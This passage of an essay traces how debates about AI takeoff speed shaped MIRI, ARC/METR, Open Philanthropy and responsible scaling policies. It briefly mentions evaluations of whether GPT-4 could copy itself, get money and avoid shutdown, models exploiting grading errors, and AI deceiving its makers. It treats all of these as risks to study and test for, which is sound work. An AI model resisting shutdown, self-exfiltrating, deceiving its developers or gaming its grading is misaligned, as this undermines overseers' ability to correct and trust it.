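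In the fast view, the software loop produces a vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then takes weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, the loop speeds up only once machines can also build chips, factories and power stations. Physical technology starts to accelerate earlier than in the fast view, and the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many people who aren't worried about AI expect neither, and think automation will speed up science modestly or not at all.

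A six-month lead in AI would matter much more in the fast world than in the slow one. Cotra argues that in the fast world it could amount to a lead of centuries in weapons. METR's report can't show which view is right, because both would predict a doubled pace on benchmarks at this stage.

### What the figures mean for the three debaters

The feedback that Yudkowsky described in 2008 now seems to exist in at least a weak form, and METR found nothing that would soon stop it. But it has developed more slowly than he expected. In 2021 he thought AI might spend a month, or an hour, being mediocre at improving AI. If METR is right about the cause of the speed-up at Anthropic, that stage has already lasted many months there.

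Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either stall or explode also looks weaker. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings would take about 14 years with an *r* of 0.9 and under eight with an *r* of 1.1. So *r* doesn't have to be exactly 1 for people to have years to react, and the published estimates include the range from 0.9 to 1.1. But all this concerns AI that still needs human researchers. Yudkowsky's forecast of weeks or hours was about AI that can do their job, and nobody has measured that yet.

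No single project has pulled away from the others either. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with its rivals' during 2026, which is surprising if the quality of a company's internal AI now determines who leads. Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

The biggest problem for Hanson's view is that progress may be accelerating inside a few companies while the world economy grows at its usual rate. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is now very hard to believe. But the argument about experiments is close to his old point that one part of an economy can't grow much faster than everything it depends on. If software alone can't sustain the feedback loop, AI companies will need far more chips and electricity. Growth would then have to spread through mining, manufacturing and construction, much as he expected.

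Christiano's prediction of how the process would start has held up best. He said AI would be mediocre at AI research before it was great at it, and in 2021 he imagined AI doubling the field's productivity, then doubling it again six months later. METR's figure is close to the start of that scenario.

Christiano's economic forecast looks more doubtful, partly because of his own new estimate. After three years of growth at the present 3 percent, world output would have to grow by 83 percent in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling. If superintelligence came within a year and output soon began to double annually, the takeoff would therefore be fast by his definition. It could still count as slow if factories and power stations took years to catch up with the software. In that case, superintelligence would have arrived before the economic growth that was supposed to give people warning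 of it.

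## How did the disputes change what researchers work on?

A gradual takeoff would give researchers years to study slightly weaker AI, while a sudden one would force them to do most of the useful work beforehand. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, recommended pushing for a gradual takeoff but focusing current safety research on a sudden one, because people would do much less safety work in total if takeoff were sudden.

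Suppose a sudden takeoff has a 30 percent chance, and people would do five times as much safety work before a gradual one. If the value of an extra hour of work is inversely proportional to the hours already spent, that hour is worth five times as much in the sudden case. An extra hour preparing for a sudden takeoff then has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a gradual one. So even someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely might reasonably prepare for it. But this holds only if people can do useful work on a machine nobody has built yet, and much of the disagreement between MIRI and Christiano was about whether they can.

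### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI announced its first technical agenda in December 2014. It was about idealized agents, which are mathematical descriptions of perfect reasoners, and contained little about the AI programs of the day. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on topics such as decision theory, corrigibility and how a machine could reason about a smarter machine.

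In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why MIRI chose these topics. They thought testing would never be enough, because a powerful search finds solutions its makers didn't imagine. In one experiment, researchers asked a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

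Soares and Fallenstein also thought theory had to come before practice, as it had in computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build it, but programmers could see from it what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

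The idea of an intelligence explosion also influenced their choice of topics. They cited Good and reasoned that smarter-than-human machines might do much of the later research, so people should concentrate on work they couldn't safely hand over. Their main example was corrigibility, since a machine with reasons to deceive its makers would be a poor choice to design one that won't deceive them. They also warned that people might become able to set off an intelligence explosion before understanding reasoning well enough to align the result, so they chose topics that would help with alignment in particular. They said the work would be useful whether smarter-than-human machines arrived in ten years or a hundred.

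Their example from decision theory shows what the research was like. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. By standard reasoning about causes, the program should still betray, because neither program can affect the other. But the copy is certain to make the same choice, so if the program cooperates, the copy will too. This observation is hard to turn into a general rule, because the copy might be written in another programming language, for instance, or make the same choice only 98 percent of the time.

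In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) listed results of this kind of research, including logical induction, a way to give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them. If nobody has calculated some very distant digit of pi, the method should put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10 percent. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet, and sets them so that no program can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. MIRI's researchers also developed new decision theories and showed how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Christiano co-authored the paper on cooperation, so he had worked on this mathematics before he argued for a different approach.

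None of these results shows how to align an AI, and Soares didn't say they did. He called the aim "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic without talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the clear concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane" without the idea of deconfusion.

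*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identifies four arguments for the mathematical program. The most modest is that it produces some useful knowledge along the way. Another is deconfusion. The two strongest are that researchers could find a theory precise enough to build at least one safe AI, and that they could find one precise enough to predict how any AI will behave. None of the four is about takeoff speed, and someone who expected a gradual takeoff could accept them all.

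Yudkowsky's belief that people would get only one try at aligning a dangerous AI explains why MIRI did mathematics better than its expectation of a sudden takeoff does. With only one try, trial and error looks useless. A sudden takeoff would make that problem worse, but the belief doesn't depend on one.

An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Later events have mostly supported this objection. Researchers found many of the alignment failures they now study, such as models that exploit errors in their grading, in working systems.

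### MIRI gives up on its new research

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which was to take up about half of its researchers' time. In 2017, MIRI also began a more ambitious program to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It wanted a general method whose results people could understand and direct.

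Soares presented this as a way to involve more people. The older mathematical work had needed a rare kind of mathematician, but good engineers could help build software that tested MIRI's ideas. He warned that the new methods wouldn't be able to do tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI kept most of the results secret, so outsiders couldn't judge them. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

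In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the 2017 program had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AI might arrive. MIRI continued to support its older mathematical work on a smaller scale.

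Neither Hanson nor Christiano had talked MIRI out of it. Soares wrote that MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives and that their next project probably wouldn't resemble what was popular elsewhere. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls this "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky was serious in his view that humanity wouldn't solve alignment.

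### From research to advocacy

In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new chief executive explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that governments would listen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of the staff had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's site for a week. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for the probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

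MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Its chief executive thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other known plan was even less likely to.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to advocacy, at least in the medium and long term. This person wanted more experiments and more work on safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies and scientific advisers than by making philosophical arguments to the public. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

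MIRI has reached a wider public. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, a congressman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the chamber in January 2026, and people as different as Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg praised it. MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. Its governance team was to work out in detail how countries could halt the development of superintelligence.

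### Christiano's route from laboratories to government

Christiano thought alignment researchers should work with known methods, so he went to work at organizations that were using them. OpenAI soon made training with human feedback part of its product. In early 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training. Some alignment researchers complained that this work had made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger. Christiano replied that developers would have adopted something like it before long, and that researchers needed it as a basis for studying harder problems.

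The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, started with theoretical problems such as the diamond in the vault. In 2022 it added a team, led by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, to test whether new models could do dangerous things. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, get money and avoid being shut down. The version they tested couldn't do this reliably. The team separated from the center in late 2023 and took the name METR.

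METR also promoted what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, tests for them regularly, and promises to pause if the model gains them before better safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months.

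In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation says that his work there and at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included evaluating the most advanced models for abilities that affect national security. He was still a senior adviser to the center when he joined the foundation's board in September 2026, and he withdrew from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI in his work there.

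Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that the safety committee Christiano joined has the final say over the release of new models. He is only one member of the committee, and he is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. When he was appointed, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

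### Why tests depend on gradual progress

Experiments on present models are worth more if later models have similar faults, and a gradual takeoff makes that more likely. Tests for dangerous abilities depend on gradual progress more directly, because a test gives useful warning only if people have time to act on it. If an ability doubles at a steady rate,

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ level that triggers the alarm)

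According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), METR found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half of the time, measured in human working time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If AI becomes dangerous when it can do 160-hour tasks, a company that has promised to stop at 40 hours has left a margin of two doublings.

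| Doubling time | Warning |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months |
| 3 to 4 months | 6 to 8 months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 1 hour | 2 hours |

The bottom rows are closer to what Yudkowsky expected in 2008, and a staged policy would be of little use there. A company can set its alarm earlier, but then it must stop for longer before any danger is visible, while its competitors carry on. To deal with this, Anthropic's first policy required new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, rose fourfold. That interval is reasonable if abilities rise steadily with computing power, but it would fail if they jumped suddenly between two tests.

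METR presented the policies as something that could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because the demanding promises take effect only if the dangerous abilities appear. This probably helps explain why competing companies adopted them so quickly. METR didn't ask companies to accept Christiano's view of takeoff, so adoption is poor evidence that they had been persuaded of it.

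A less welcome implication of gradual takeoff for alignment researchers is that companies will do much of their work anyway. A company that uses AI to answer questions will naturally also use it to check the answers, which is a simple form of amplification. Researchers who worry about catastrophe would then do best to look for problems that companies won't solve in the ordinary course of business. These are probably the ones customers can't see, since a company has little reason to fix a fault nobody notices and may even train its models in ways that hide it.

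### Forecasts and funders

AI Impacts grew out of the disagreement about how to forecast AI. Katja Grace and Christiano started it in 2014 as a project within MIRI, to collect evidence that both sides could use. Besides studying technological jumps, it runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. The 352 researchers who responded in 2016 together gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. The 2,778 surveyed in 2023 moved that date to 2047. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released in that interval.

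Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked, commissioned a series of longer reports. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft, the most influential, estimates when training a transformative AI will become affordable. It starts with how much computation a brain does, for which her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had suggested around 10¹⁵ operations a second. One way to guess the training cost is to count what a brain does while growing up:

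10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ operations

A much higher guess, roughly 10⁴¹ operations, counts all the computation in the brains of our ancestors since nervous systems evolved. Cotra weighed several such guesses against the falling price of computing and how much companies might spend, and put the median date at around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation a brain uses is a very poor guide to how much a machine of a different design would need. The guesses span 17 powers of ten, which gives his objection some force, though Cotra was open about how uncertain they were.

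Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a major priority in 2016, before these reports were written. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, judged then that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. The reports examined that judgment in more detail, and Karnofsky used them in 2021 to defend it publicly. They probably did more to persuade other people than to change Open Philanthropy's views.

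Open Philanthropy did not choose a side on takeoff either. It funded both approaches, which was reasonable if it was unsure who was right. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time. In 2020 it also gave MIRI $4.38 million, more than twice what MIRI had received from everyone else by the end of that year.

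Forecasts now affect plans much more directly. Eight days after METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) used it to argue that superintelligence was probably less than two years away. Jurkovic concluded that most people in AI safety without technical jobs were working on plans that would take too long. The post recommends that they instead spend the next six to twelve months pressing AI companies or the government of California for a pause or a much slower pace, or lobby in Washington if there is a major accident. It recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure how far AI has automated research and investigate incidents, to provide evidence to support a pause. This advice follows from the short forecast, and if that forecast is wrong by ten years, much of the slower work that Jurkovic wants people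 to drop would have been worth finishing.

### What happened to Hanson's ideas?

Hanson's influence is clearest in how people forecast. AI Impacts' records of past technologies are outside-view evidence, the kind he relied on in his 2008 forecast. In reports for Open Philanthropy, Roodman and Davidson took up his question of whether economic history points to another acceleration in growth. Open Philanthropy also gave Hanson a grant in 2016 to study AI scenarios. People now settle arguments about AI with bets and prediction markets like the ones he spent years promoting, though other people built the most popular sites.

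Hanson's conclusions had much less effect. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI risk was getting too much attention for such an early stage, but the field kept growing. No leading AI company or government safety institute has made brain emulation a large part of its plans.

Emulation has supporters at MIRI, but for reasons Hanson didn't give. He expected emulations to transform the economy. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people aren't clever enough to align a superintelligence, so they would rather halt AI and make people smarter, perhaps by turning human minds into software. Those smarter people would then work on alignment. One reader of the announcement thought emulation was many decades away, and another warned that even a kind person might destroy everyone by accident after millions of years of superhuman thought.

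### How the essays found researchers and donors

Recruitment was one of MIRI's aims. By its own account, from about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in clear thinking and in threats to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky wrote all of the Sequences in that period, hoping that people who learned to reason well would see why AI was dangerous. Some of them later worked for MIRI or gave it money.

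MIRI later recruited more directly. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described running workshops on AI risk for technical people and managing grants that let people study machine learning for three months before moving into safety work. He had also led a group along the US East Coast to visit readers of Alexander's blog *Slate Star Codex*. These activities show where MIRI expected to find recruits, but not how many joined because of their reading.

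The fundraising figures give a better idea of how large this public was. They come from Soares (2015), MIRI (2018) and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

| Fundraiser | Raised from donors | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | About $2,400 |
| Winter 2018 | $946,981 | 345 | About $2,700 |
| December 2025 | $1,802,437 | About 350 | About $5,100 |

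The number of donors to MIRI hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, even though AI had become front-page news and Yudkowsky and Soares had written a bestseller. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. MIRI fell well short of its $6 million target. Soon after, it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

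A few readers therefore had far more influence than the rest. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, says he became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He later financed much of the AI safety field, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave MIRI $903,000 in 2020 and added $1.6 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser.

### A field with its own culture

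Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities of the community that these readers joined: building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research, and holding prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. They describe an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads the forums' research in the evenings. They say many real careers are much like this.

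They also point to money from the Future Fund, which was funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and in 2022 paid for many organizations and projects that spread the community's ideas. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued. Other critics have used the study to argue that one group's ideas have too much influence on policy. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it when describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking.

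This is good evidence that people in the field learn from the same sources and reward one another for working on the same questions. It can't show that their conclusions are wrong, since physicists also share textbooks, journals and prizes. It matters more whether people outside the group can correct its mistakes. Science has ways to do this, such as peer review by strangers, but much of the field's early work appeared on blogs.

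When somebody posted the study on LessWrong, the replies were about its long paragraphs and how hard it was to find the main point. But people in the field have made criticisms similar to the study's. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked them in interviews from 2023 and early 2024 what big mistakes the community had made, and the answers included relying too much on theoretical argument and being too insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

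The culture also affects what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining it as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how researchers and organizations in the field talk. Someone who works on biased hiring software meets that definition, but probably wouldn't find many readers of the Sequences doing similar work.

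### Would it have happened anyway?

Researchers could have reached many of the same priorities without these debates. Concern about losing control of machines is much older; the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines could bring a catastrophe nearer. Researchers were also training programs with human feedback by 2009, for reasons unrelated to takeoff. Companies that wanted to sell language models needed them to follow instructions and not insult customers. By 2020, anyone who wanted to experiment on a fairly general AI had to study large neural networks, because nothing else worked as well.

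| Change | Can it be traced to an argument? |
|---|---|
| MIRI's work on idealized agents | Yes, mainly to the claim that alignment must work the first time |
| Training with human feedback | Partly: Christiano developed it for alignment, but companies had their own reasons to want it |
| Testing whether AI can copy itself or avoid shutdown | Yes, to the shared fear that AI could take control |
| Policies that add safeguards in stages | Partly: METR proposed them, but they need no agreement about takeoff |
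| MIRI abandoning its 2017 program | No, it made too little progress |
| MIRI's turn to advocacy | The aim yes, the timing no |
| Most alignment researchers studying language models | Mostly no, though Christiano argued for it early |

The tests for self-copying are the clearest case of influence on the companies. A company worried about lawsuits would test for insults, bad medical advice and perhaps help with weapons, but it would be much less likely to test whether its chatbot could rent a server and keep itself running. ARC's team tested for this because its members took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, an idea that had reached them largely through the circle around Yudkowsky and Christiano.

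MIRI turned to advocacy in response to events. Yudkowsky had believed for twenty years that unaligned superintelligence would be disastrous, but for most of that time MIRI had more hope in technical work than in governments. It changed its mind after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also began to warn about extinction in 2023, and MIRI called their statements pivotal.

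Large changes are harder to trace to the argument about takeoff speed alone. Yudkowsky and Christiano chose different research mainly because they disagreed about whether ordinary machine learning could be aligned, and about how much people could learn about strong systems from weak ones. Takeoff speed affected both questions but didn't settle them. Open Philanthropy paid for both kinds of research, and METR designed its policies for people who disagreed. The argument probably had more effect on individual researchers deciding how to spend the next few years, as Jurkovic's advice shows, but such decisions leave few records.

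The success of deep learning and the companies' money weren't fully independent of the debates either. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Altman may have been exaggerating, and other people would surely have built large language models eventually, but if Altman was even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create the companies that Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop.
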